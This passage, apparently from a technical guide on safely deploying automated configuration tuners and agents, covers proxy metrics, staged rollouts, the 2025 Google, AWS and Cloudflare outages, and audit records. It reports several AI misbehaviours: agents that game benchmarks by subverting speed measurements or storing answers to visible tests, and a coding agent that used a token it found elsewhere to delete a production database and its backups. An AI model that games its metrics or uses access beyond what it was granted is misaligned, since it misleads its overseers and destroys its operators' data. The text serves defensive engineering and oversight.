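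A weighted sum of several counters isn't a safe substitute either, because the right weights depend on the workload. Collecting the real metric is usually better. Connecting a new application's metrics to TuxBot took less than 30 minutes in most cases, although a few programs needed code changes. If collecting the metric every few seconds takes too many resources, an hourly sample is enough to show that a counter is improving while users wait longer.

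### Counting only the requests that finish

Monitoring software often calculates average latency only from requests that received a response, so an agent can lower the average by preventing slow requests from getting one.

Take 1,000 requests in five groups of 200, with response times of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 250 milliseconds. The mean is 80 milliseconds. If the service rejects the slowest 20%, the mean of the rest is

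$$\frac{20 + 30 + 40 + 60}{4} = 37.5$$

Mean latency has fallen by 53% and p95 latency from 250 to 60 milliseconds, yet no request has become faster and 200 customers have received an error. The size of the effect depends on how response times are spread. In the queueing model from the previous section, leaving out the slowest 20% lowers the mean by about 40%.

An agent can lower measured latency by dropping requests, even without a parameter called "reject". A time limit of 100 milliseconds has the same effect, and a very short queue can too. In the extreme case, a monitoring program might report a latency of zero when no request finishes, so a setting that blocks everyone would get the best possible score.

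The remedy is to calculate mean latency over every request that customers sent, including rejected ones. If each rejected request counts as 1,000 milliseconds, the mean in the example rises to 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 230 milliseconds, so the agent gains nothing by rejecting requests. This penalty is better than banning rejections, which are sometimes the only way to relieve an overload. A fall in the share of requests answered while latency improves is a sign of this problem.

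A similar gap appeared in a case where nobody had tried to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that an AI model had written under constant human supervision. The compiler had passed all of its developers' tests, which used more than 900 valid C programs. Zhao and colleagues then ran their own tests, some of which checked whether the compiler rejected invalid programs. It passed 97.8% of their basic tests but only 83.3% of the wider set, mostly because it accepted programs that it should have rejected. The original tests included only valid programs, so they gave nobody a reason to work on rejecting invalid ones.

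### Costs that nothing measures

MySQL normally forces its log to disk before it confirms a transaction, so that the transaction survives a crash. This takes time, particularly on shared storage. In the bank data centre where Van Aken and colleagues ran their field study, a write took about 8.3 milliseconds on average. A connection that waited for one such write per transaction could complete at most about 120 transactions per second (1 / 0.0083).

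Setting innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit to 2 can remove that wait. The database then forces the log to disk only about once a second, so a power failure may erase up to a second of confirmed transactions. At 1,500 transactions per second, that could mean losing 1,500 orders that customers believe they have placed.

An agent rewarded for throughput receives the benefit in every round. If the server loses power once a year and a round lasts three minutes, the harm could appear in only one round out of 175,000. Even then, the reward would reflect a few minutes of downtime but not the missing orders. More training won't teach the agent to avoid a harm that it almost never encounters and that its reward doesn't include.

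This example is a calculation, not a recorded incident, but changing how a database handles its log can greatly increase the throughput a tuner is set to maximise. In Van Aken and colleagues' test of MySQL 5.6, changing the sizes of the main buffer and the redo log, which the database uses to recover after a crash, raised throughput from 113 to 1,514 transactions per second. Across the MySQL and PostgreSQL versions they tested, tuning these two values alone gave 75–95% of the throughput that machine-learning tuners reached with ten parameters. The documentation recommends a larger redo log, and this doesn't put confirmed transactions at risk. However, it can slow recovery, which a throughput test doesn't measure.

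Weakened durability doesn't show up on performance graphs, but engineers can find it by comparing each setting with a list of protected values, or by cutting the power to a test copy under load and checking after the restart that every confirmed transaction is still there. Not letting the agent change the parameter, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general result about costs of this kind. They adapt an economic model of employees whose pay depends on only part of their work. An agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, of which the evaluation measures only some. People give an aspect the weight w, and the evaluation gives each measured aspect the weight r. The agent acts as if the weights were

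$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if not}$$

where λ is how far the evaluation, as opposed to the people's goal, drives its behaviour.

Suppose speed and durability both have w = 1, the evaluation measures only speed, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for speed and 0.5 for durability. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on speed and 20% on durability, although people would want an even split. An ordinary tuner has no information about the goal except its reward, so its λ is effectively 1 and its weight on durability is zero.

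The proof shows that the result falls short of the best possible one, but not that it is worse than doing nothing. A tuner could ignore recovery time completely and still leave the service better off than with its default values.

### Costs that arrive later or somewhere else

PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows until a background process called autovacuum cleans them up. Suppose the cleaning uses 5% of the database's capacity, and that without it performance drops by one percentage point a day as the tables grow. Turning autovacuum off first improves performance by 5%. After five days the gain is gone, and after a month the database is 25% slower than before.

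An agent that tests each setting for ten minutes measures only the gain. This is especially likely if every test starts from a fresh copy of the data, as in the study by Van Aken and colleagues, who restored the database before each run to make the comparisons fair. They also changed CDBTune's algorithm to ignore future rewards, assuming that a setting affects performance only while it is in force. Restoring the data makes that assumption largely true in the test, but it may be false on a live database.

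Planning ahead helps only with short delays. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten-minute rounds, harm that arrives five hours (30 rounds) later has a weight of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The autovacuum example takes five days to break even, so the agent would ignore the later harm even if it affected the agent's rewards. The practical check is to leave the chosen setting unchanged for a week or more and see whether its advantage shrinks.

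Tuning one service can also harm another. Suppose an online shop and a reporting tool share a database that can run 100 queries at once. The shop's agent raises the shop's limit from 50 connections to 90, which leaves only ten for the reporting tool at busy times. The shop gets faster and its agent receives a higher reward, but another team's reports arrive late.

Many tuning experiments can't detect this kind of harm. In the *TuxBot* tests, for example, each machine ran one benchmark at a time, although most Linux parameters affect every program on a machine. An operator can publish the time of every change the agent makes, so that other teams can check whether their own problems began then. Limiting the agent's use of shared resources such as connections, disk traffic and network capacity also helps.

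### Interfering with the measurement

In all the cases so far, the measurement was accurate but incomplete. If an agent can change the software around the measurement, it can also make the measurement false.

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can speed up the software that runs another language model. Each agent had two hours and full control of a machine with one H100 graphics processor and an internet connection. It had to set up a server for Mistral-7B, a small language model, and make it as fast as possible. The four objectives were a quick start to each answer, fast generation of long answers, high throughput with up to 64 simultaneous requests, and a balance of all three. The researchers ran 15 agent configurations three times on each objective, for 180 runs in total.

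The score is the speed-up over a simple server written with the PyTorch library, averaged over the four objectives with a geometric mean. A run that fails a check or ends without a working server counts as 1, meaning no speed-up, so an agent can't raise its average by excluding failed runs.

| Method | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser | 11.53 |
| TPE, another Bayesian optimiser | 11.25 |
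| Random search | 10.20 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 |
| vLLM with default values | 4.05 |
| Weakest agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.24 |

The three search methods also had two hours, but they could only set vLLM's documented options. The agents could do almost anything, yet the median run tried just one set of non-default vLLM options. Nearly all the agents mentioned the right techniques, but few tested them systematically. With many simultaneous requests, every agent's average was below vLLM's default result of 48.7. The search method SMAC also fell slightly short, at 46.7, so search didn't always beat the default.

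Each result had to pass two checks. The server had to keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. A separate language-model agent then inspected the run for forbidden behaviour, such as returning prepared text or swapping in a different model.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 117 |
| Failed or didn't complete the accuracy check | 34 |
| Ended without a working server | 18 |
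| Flagged by the integrity check | 11 |

The 11 flagged runs are 6% of the total and include kinds of cheating other than false speed measurements. People reviewed 50 runs by hand and found that the inspecting agent had wrongly flagged none and missed one violation, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

One flagged run, by GPT-5.3 Codex, reported 118 million tokens per second and 6.4 nanoseconds per token. Judging by the run's records, the agent had subverted the measurement and the model was no faster. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6, which was based on the original model's 128 correct answers. Without the integrity check, the run would have been counted as an enormous success.

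A measurement can also go wrong without deliberate interference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a language model that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The model's replies no longer contained ratings, so the test software recorded a 3 for each reply. Because 3 happened to be close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the broken version.

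This is one engineer's account of his own systems, but the same thing could easily happen in configuration tuning. If a setting breaks the monitoring and the software records missing latency as zero, any tuner will favour that setting, so a missing measurement should count as a failed round.

### How often visible gains are hollow

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents improved a visible metric without improving a hidden one. In one experiment, agents optimised 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one kind of calculation on a graphics processor. The visible metric was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden metric was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the visible metric improved and the hidden one didn't. On ten algorithm problems, where the hidden metric used a larger set of test cases, the figure was 46.8%.

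Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking, which seems too broad. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which random variation could hide. The kernel's improvement is real, but it barely affects training time. Under the stricter definition, a case would count only if training became slower. The figures are still a useful warning against assuming that tuning one component will benefit the whole system.

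The problem grew as the agents kept searching. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

Another of their experiments shows how selecting programs by score can make the result worse. An agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the second program because it compared only visible scores.

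### What the remedies catch and miss

A held-out outcome, such as the throughput figure for Workload Manager, is the most general check, because it can reveal a failure that nobody predicted. Wahi's system raises a warning whenever the score used for optimisation rises and the held-out score doesn't. This rule would give too many warnings if it were applied to every round of a live service. If both measures only fluctuate at random, the reward rises in half the rounds and the held-out outcome fails to rise in half of those, so a quarter of all rounds would trigger a warning. Comparing averages over a week or more would be much more reliable.

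Engineers also have to avoid using the held-out outcome in any decision about the agent. If they choose the version with the best held-out result, luck will inflate that result, as it does with the best of many noisy trials.

Making the visible tests more thorough can narrow or widen the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features and left the hidden tests unchanged, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. More thorough tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and don't help much when the work is too difficult.

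Guard metrics don't count towards the agent's reward, but a change is stopped or reversed when one of them crosses a limit. Error rate, the share of requests answered, memory use and the latency of neighbouring services are good candidates. Guard metrics protect only against harms that someone anticipated, and each one adds false alarms. If ten independent guard metrics each give a false alarm in 1% of rounds, at least one will go off in almost 10% of rounds. An agent may also settle just inside a limit, so the limit should be a level that people would accept permanently.

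A plausibility bound is a limit used to reject results that can't be true. An engineer could have worked one out before the 118-million-token run. The processor has to read nearly all of Mistral-7B's 7 billion weights to generate each token, which is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 reads roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce about 210 tokens per second for one user. Compressing the model and guessing several tokens at once can multiply that speed several times, but the reported speed was more than 500,000 times the 210 tokens per second.

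A plausibility bound should be based on the hardware's limits, because a surprising improvement can be real. A rule that rejected any gain above tenfold would have rejected the 13-fold rise in MySQL's throughput. However, no plausibility bound will catch a false gain of 20%.

Stopping early gives the optimiser fewer chances to find a flaw in the proxy. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a speed-up of 3.37 with a two-hour limit but only 3.24 with eight hours. Part of the decline came from more failed and invalid runs, including some flagged for reward hacking. Stopping early wouldn't have helped with the PostgreSQL counters, because they were the wrong objective from the first round. Early stopping also doesn't suit a live agent that has to follow changing traffic. That agent can instead stay close to settings where engineers have seen the proxy track the goal.

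Asking an agent to check itself is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. Reviews after each big jump in the public metric cut the hacking rate on GPU kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. On the kernels, reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

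### A list of numbers or a command line

How much protection a tuner needs depends mainly on what it can change. A bandit such as Bluefin can only choose numbers within fixed ranges. If its parameters allow, it can still follow a misleading counter, cut off slow requests, weaken durability or shift load onto another service. It can also happen to choose a setting that breaks the monitoring, but it can't edit the monitoring program, replace the benchmark or store answers to a test.

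Engineers can also examine a bandit's options in advance. Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial pairs of proxy and goal are unhackable. This doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is safe, but it makes checking worthwhile. On a test copy, engineers can try the extremes of each parameter and a sample of combinations, and check whether the proxy and the goal rank them in the same order. If a setting ranks high on the proxy but near the bottom on the goal, they can change the reward or narrow a parameter's range before the agent starts.

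No such list exists for an agent with a shell, a command line through which it can run any program. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation falls further behind as an agent gains tools, because tools can also interact. Suppose each tool and half of all pairs of tools need a check, but engineers write only one check per tool. With five tools, they write 5 of the 10 checks needed, and with 20 tools, they write 20 of 115. The one-half figure is an assumption, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools.

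The agent must therefore have no way to alter the measurement. A separate machine should generate the test traffic, time the responses and store the results, using passwords that the agent doesn't have. Wahi divides the work in a similar way, so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. A language model also can't approve a change that has failed a mechanical check. He includes some test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

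The freedom a shell gives an agent has some value. When *INFERENCEBENCH* counted the best valid configuration an agent had measured at any point in a run, the top agents beat every search method on two of the four objectives, reaching 7.84 against 5.06 for a quick start and 18.07 against 15.23 for long answers. Each agent figure is the best of 15 agent configurations, so luck probably inflates it, and the agents often failed to keep what they had found.

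An operator can use that freedom without giving the agent access to the live service. The agent explores on an isolated machine and hands over only a list of parameter values. Ordinary code checks the list against the permitted ranges, and a machine that the agent has never touched measures the result.

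## Releasing automated changes and undoing them

Companies usually release new software in stages, but they often apply configuration changes to every machine at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the network company published after two large outages, describes the difference. Each new version went first to Cloudflare's employees, then to free users and then to everyone else, and the release system could withdraw it automatically if something looked wrong. A configuration change skipped these stages and could reach almost every server within seconds.

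Configuration changes also get less testing than code changes. Engineers test a program with the values they expect it to have, so a new value can trigger code that has never run. The change can seem harmless because nobody has edited the program. A tuner adds to the risk by constantly issuing new values, usually without anyone reading them.

Three outages in 2025 started with a bad value or record of this kind. None involved a learning agent, but a bad value from a tuner could spread in the same way.

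### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud services around the world began returning errors. In its incident report, Google traced the problem to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced the full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google had added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released the code region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there was none during the release, so the staged rollout didn't test the code that later failed.

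The policy that arrived on 12 June had blank fields. Google doesn't say whether a person or a program created it. Because quotas apply worldwide, the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery in one of the largest regions still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control didn't wait a random time before retrying or wait longer after each failure, which can prevent this kind of overload.

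The main missing safeguard was a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. The company also plans to spread global data gradually, even when a setting has to apply worldwide.

### AWS: an old plan replaces a new one

Programs find Amazon's DynamoDB database through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which servers should receive traffic. Three independent programs called Enactors apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two Enactors interfered with each other on 19 October 2025. The plan numbers below are invented.

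1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, then starts applying it. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 110 to every address.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. It doesn't repeat its check, which is now out of date.
4. Enactor B deletes plans much older than 110, including plan 100.
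5. The regional address now has no servers behind it. The deletion also prevents every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation can't repair the error.

Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

Other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, and it couldn't do so without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many servers to contact that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, the self-sustaining overload described earlier. AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, but launches of new virtual machines didn't return to normal until 14 hours after the outage began.

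Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have prevented step 3, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have prevented step 4. A staged rollout of each plan might not have helped, because nothing in AWS's account indicates that either plan was wrong when the Planner created it.

### Cloudflare: a file that grew too long

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it looks at. A database query produces this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. The model only reads the file, so no learning agent chose a bad value in this case.

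Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions on 18 November made the query return duplicate rows. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program crashed. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

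Recovery was slow because the fault came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an updated part and sometimes on an old one, and every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one. The engineers suspected an attack, particularly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and engineers restored an old file at 14:30.

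Cloudflare's software checked the length of the file, but it crashed when the check failed. It should have kept using the previous file. The older version of the program didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

Simple code could have recognised the bad value in each of these outages, since the fields were blank, the address had no servers and the file was too long. But a check is useful only if the system can do something safe when a value fails the check.

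Cloudflare had a smaller outage less than three weeks later. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing a buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off everywhere at once. The off switch triggered an old bug, and websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The engineers had used this switch before, but never on this type of rule, which shows that off switches need testing like any other change.

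### Incidents involving AI agents

The best-documented case of an AI agent changing a production system is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025, and it deleted an environment and rebuilt it, interrupting a service for 13 hours.

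Amazon blames user error. It says that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that AI was involved only by coincidence, and that the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reports that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that nobody else had to approve its changes. These accounts are compatible. The agent could take a destructive action because people had given it too much access. AWS later required peer review for access to production systems.

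A more serious loss, at the software company PocketOS in 2026, came from deleted data rather than a configuration change. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. A coding agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its login details, found an unrestricted access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS restored part of the data from a backup.

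News reports also connected AI to a series of outages in November 2026, but for a different reason. Organisations were hurrying to install patches for security flaws that AI had found, and some of the patches caused failures (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*; Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Neither report describes an agent changing a configuration.

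None of these incidents involved a tuner such as SelfTune or OPPerTune. This is only weak evidence that such tuners are safe, because few companies run them on live systems and small outages may never become public.

### A staged release, step by step

Cloudflare has since extended its staged process to most of its internal configuration changes. Each team has to define the measurements that count as success, the order of the rollout and the response to a failure. For a tuner, the whole procedure could look like this:

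1. **Validate the setting.** Check it against the ranges and rules for each parameter. Also check that it isn't empty, too long or older than the setting in force.
2. **Apply it to a few machines.** Start where a failure would do the least harm. Cloudflare starts with free customers for some services.
3. **Compare.** Measure these machines against similar ones that still have the old setting, over the same period.
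4. **Widen in steps.** Wait and compare again after each step.
5. **Keep the last good setting on every machine.** A machine can then return to it even if the central system is down.
6. **Roll back when a guard metric crosses its limit.** Do this automatically. If the rollback requires restarts, spread them out so that the machines don't overload a shared database.

According to a follow-up by Cloudflare, a machine that receives a file it can't read keeps the old file if it has one. If it doesn't, the service either continues without the feature or stops, depending on what the team chose in advance. Continuing makes sense for a bot score, but probably not for a password check. Cloudflare's own assessment is that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

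Staged releases can still be frequent. One Cloudflare system started more than 50 staged deployments in seven days. Urgent security changes are a harder case because a slow rollout leaves customers exposed for longer, but Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs near-instant changes.

An operator can also limit the size of the change instead of the number of machines. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that removes input data from ad-ranking models. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning. After a controlled test, it typically removes the data from another 1–2% of cases each day, and it can pause or reverse the process if a guard metric crosses its limit. Gradual removal avoided 50–55% of the performance loss caused by removing the data all at once. Part of the benefit came from giving the models, which retrain continuously,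 time to adapt. A database doesn't adapt to a smaller buffer in this way, so the main advantage of a gradual change would be the chance to stop early.

### How large the first group should be

A larger group or a longer wait makes small problems easier to detect but exposes more users to the new setting. If each of n machines handles q requests per second and the release system takes t seconds to react, the number of affected requests is

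$$n \times q \times t \times (\text{share of requests affected})$$

Suppose a service has 1,000 machines that each handle 100 requests per second, and a new setting makes every request fail. If the system reacts after 30 seconds, 30,000 requests fail when only a first group of ten machines has the setting, and 3 million fail when every machine has it. In Cloudflare's December outage, engineers took 24 minutes to start reversing the change. In this example, a delay that long with every machine affected would mean 144 million failed requests.

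Small slowdowns take longer to detect. Suppose average latency differs permanently between machines by 10% (one standard deviation), and each machine's hourly average varies by a further 20%. Comparing n changed machines with n unchanged ones over h hours gives a standard error, in per cent, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(10^2 + \frac{20^2}{h}\right)}$$

If the system rolls back when the difference exceeds two standard errors, it will wrongly reject about 2.3% of harmless settings. It will catch a slowdown of three standard errors about 84% of the time, and the table uses that size as the smallest slowdown the system can reliably detect.

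| Changed machines | Wait, hours | Requests exposed, millions | Smallest detectable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 24 | 86 | 14% |
| 50 | 1 | 18 | 13% |
| 50 | 4 | 72 | 8.5% |
| 200 | 1 | 72 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 24 | 1,728 | 3.2% |

Releasing a change to 50 machines for four hours exposes as many requests to it as releasing it to 200 machines for one hour, but engineers can detect a smaller slowdown with the larger group because waiting averages out hourly noise but not the permanent differences between machines. They can remove most of those differences by also comparing each machine with its own earlier results. With a long enough record, the smallest slowdown they could detect in a day with ten machines would fall from 14% to about 5.5%.

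A long wait is still useful for problems that develop slowly, such as memory filling up, or that appear only at busy times. The first group must also be small enough for the other machines to take over its work. If all 1,000 machines are 80% busy and a group of 200 fails, the remaining 800 will be 100% busy and queues will grow.

Choosing machines at random can miss rare types. If 20 of the 1,000 machines have an older disk that fails with the new setting, a random group of ten has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a group of 50 still has a 35% chance. It's better to deliberately include a few machines of each type.

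For this service, a reasonable schedule would be 10 machines for 10 minutes to catch crashes, 50 machines for four hours, 200 for a day, and then the rest. A 5% slowdown would go undetected in the group of 50 about 59% of the time, but the group of 200 would almost certainly reveal it. The system should run the latency comparison only at the end of each stage. If it checked every hour for a day with the same limit, and the checks were independent, it would reject a harmless setting 42% of the time. Frequent checks for serious failures need a much wider limit.

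### When the settings never stop changing

Continuous tuning fits this procedure poorly because there is no single release to approve. Microsoft's Workload Manager runs on hundreds of thousands of machines, and Karthikeyan and colleagues report that SelfTune was tuning about a third of them. With one agent per machine and one reward a day, that means tens of thousands of new values daily, too many for people to review.

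People can instead approve the tuner's code, the reward, the permitted ranges and the step size, which determine those values. A change to any of these should go through a staged release. Microsoft introduced SelfTune itself gradually, and operators began extending it to all the machines after seeing the early results.

Using a separate agent for each machine limits the effect of one agent's unlucky choice to that machine, but it doesn't protect against a shared mistake. If a new version of the reward has the wrong sign, every agent will start changing settings in the wrong direction, even though each step is small and within the allowed range.

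Small steps can also hide a gradual decline. If every round makes the service 1% slower than the round before, no single comparison looks alarming, but after 30 rounds the service is 35% slower. The release system therefore has to compare the tuned machines with a control group that keeps fixed settings, not with their own results from the previous round.

Undoing a change means restoring the agent's stored values as well as the setting. Suppose Bluefin, SelfTune's algorithm, has moved a parameter from 0.5 to 0.9, and a guard metric triggers a return to 0.5. If the agent's stored value is still 0.9, the agent will try a setting close to 0.9 in the next round. The operator should therefore save the agent's stored values with each good setting.

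As settings diverge across machines, debugging and updating software become harder. An engineer investigating a slow machine has to know what values it had at the time. A software update that works with the default buffer size may run out of memory on a machine whose agent has doubled it. Engineers should therefore test each update with a sample of the settings in use, including the most extreme ones.

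### A tuner and an autoscaler working against each other

Many services already have an autoscaler, which adds machines when the service is busy and removes them when it is quiet. A tuner that responds to the same measurement as the autoscaler can conflict with it.

In this invented example, 180 requests are always in progress and each occupies one worker process. The autoscaler changes the number of machines, and the tuner changes the number of workers on each machine. Both have a target of 60% of workers busy. The tuner learned its policy on a test cluster with a fixed number of machines, where the right response was to multiply the number of workers by (busy share / 60%). The autoscaler applies the same rule to the number of machines.

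| Round | Machines | Workers per machine | Total workers | Busy | What both controllers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 90% | multiply by 1.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 40% | multiply by 2/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 90% | multiply by 1.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 40% | multiply by 2/3 |

In round 1, the service has ten machines with 20 workers each, or 200 workers, and needs 300. One controller could reach 300 alone by raising the number of machines to 15, and the other could do so by raising the number of workers per machine to 30. Because both act, the total rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, to 450. Both then correct in the other direction, and the service returns to where it started. It switches between overloaded and half idle forever, although the traffic never changes.

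If the tuner is still learning, it also learns the wrong values for its actions. Adding workers leaves the service too idle and removing them leaves it too busy, so both actions earn a poor reward, and nothing in the tuner's input shows that the autoscaler caused half of each change.

One remedy is to make the controllers act at different speeds. If the autoscaler acts first and the tuner waits for the result, the autoscaler adds five machines, 60% of the workers are then busy, and the tuner has nothing to correct. Another remedy is to let only one controller set the resource. Karthikeyan and colleagues did this with Kubernetes, where SelfTune adjusted the autoscaler's parameters and left the autoscaler to set how much processor time each application got.

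A related oscillation occurred during the AWS outage. AWS's load-balancing service uses health checks to remove faulty servers. As new servers came online, the network settings they needed often hadn't arrived, so healthy servers failed a check, dropped out of service, passed the next check and returned. The repeated changes overloaded the system that ran the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered another automatic mechanism that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning that mechanism off. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. A similar limit on how far a tuner can move a parameter in an hour would make any oscillation smaller.

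### How much authority to give the agent

An operator can let an agent advise, act within fixed limits or act freely. Each level requires different evidence.

| Authority | What happens | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | The agent proposes a setting, and a person decides whether to apply it | Its proposals beat the current settings on a test copy |
| Act within fixed bounds | Separate code checks each setting and applies it | The worst permitted settings are tolerable, rollback works in a rehearsal, and a controlled experiment shows a benefit |
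| Act freely | The agent can run any command | Operators can rebuild everything it can reach, and nothing else depends on it |

It is sensible to start by having the agent propose changes for engineers to review, but a good record of proposals doesn't justify letting it act alone. Suppose engineers review 300 proposals and find none harmful. The rate of harmful proposals could still be 1%, because a sample of 300 would then have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰). If the agent then issued 30,000 values a day, as a deployment the size of SelfTune's could, 300 of them might be harmful. The bounds therefore have to keep the harm from any single value small. Reviewers also tend to read less carefully after approving many good proposals.

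To justify letting the agent act within bounds, engineers can use the earlier test of extreme values to find the worst permitted settings. They should also deliberately apply a bad setting to one test machine and confirm that the system detects and reverses it. The results apply only to similar conditions, so after a major change in hardware or traffic, the agent should go back to only recommending changes until engineers have repeated the tests.

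Language-model agents can also work within limits, as TuxBot does. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an agent more freedom with SchedCP, which lets it write new Linux schedulers, the programs that decide which task runs next. They first gave a coding agent full access to a machine and asked for a simple scheduler. The agent succeeded in one of three attempts, after 33 minutes, and could have crashed the machine during testing.

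SchedCP lets an agent write a scheduler but controls its installation separately. Linux's checker makes sure that the scheduler uses memory safely and finishes. A second check looks for scheduling faults, such as tasks that never get to run, and a third runs the scheduler in a small virtual machine. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP issues a signed token that permits a trial deployment, and it restores the old scheduler if performance drops. The agent never needs administrator rights. The best configuration it found made a software-building task run 1.79 times as fast as under Linux's default scheduler. These preliminary tests measured speed, not how often the checks stop a harmful scheduler.

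No reasonable number of tests can justify letting an agent act freely on a live service, because it can always do something the tests didn't cover. Written instructions don't solve this. Crane concluded from the PocketOS incident that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits have to be in the infrastructure. An agent with a command line should therefore run on an isolated machine.

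### Records of what the agent did

SelfTune stores the parameter values and the reward for every round. This is enough for learning, but an engineer who has to explain an outage needs more:

- the time, the machine, and the values before and after the change
- the versions of the tuner, the reward and the permitted ranges
- the measurements the agent used, and the probability with which it chose the setting
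- the results of validation and the guard metrics
- who or what approved the change, and whether anything reversed it

These records take little space. At one kilobyte each, 30,000 changes a day add up to 30 megabytes, or about 11 gigabytes a year.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the records, and they should be kept on a system that doesn't depend on the service the agent tunes. During its June outage, Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had brought down its status system. The outage also brought down some customers' own monitoring.

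A language model's explanation of its behaviour can't replace these records. The PocketOS agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken, but a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate. The record of commands and access tokens is better evidence. An operator can test the records by picking a machine and a minute at random and asking an engineer to work out from the records which setting was in force, why the tuner chose it and how to restore the previous one.
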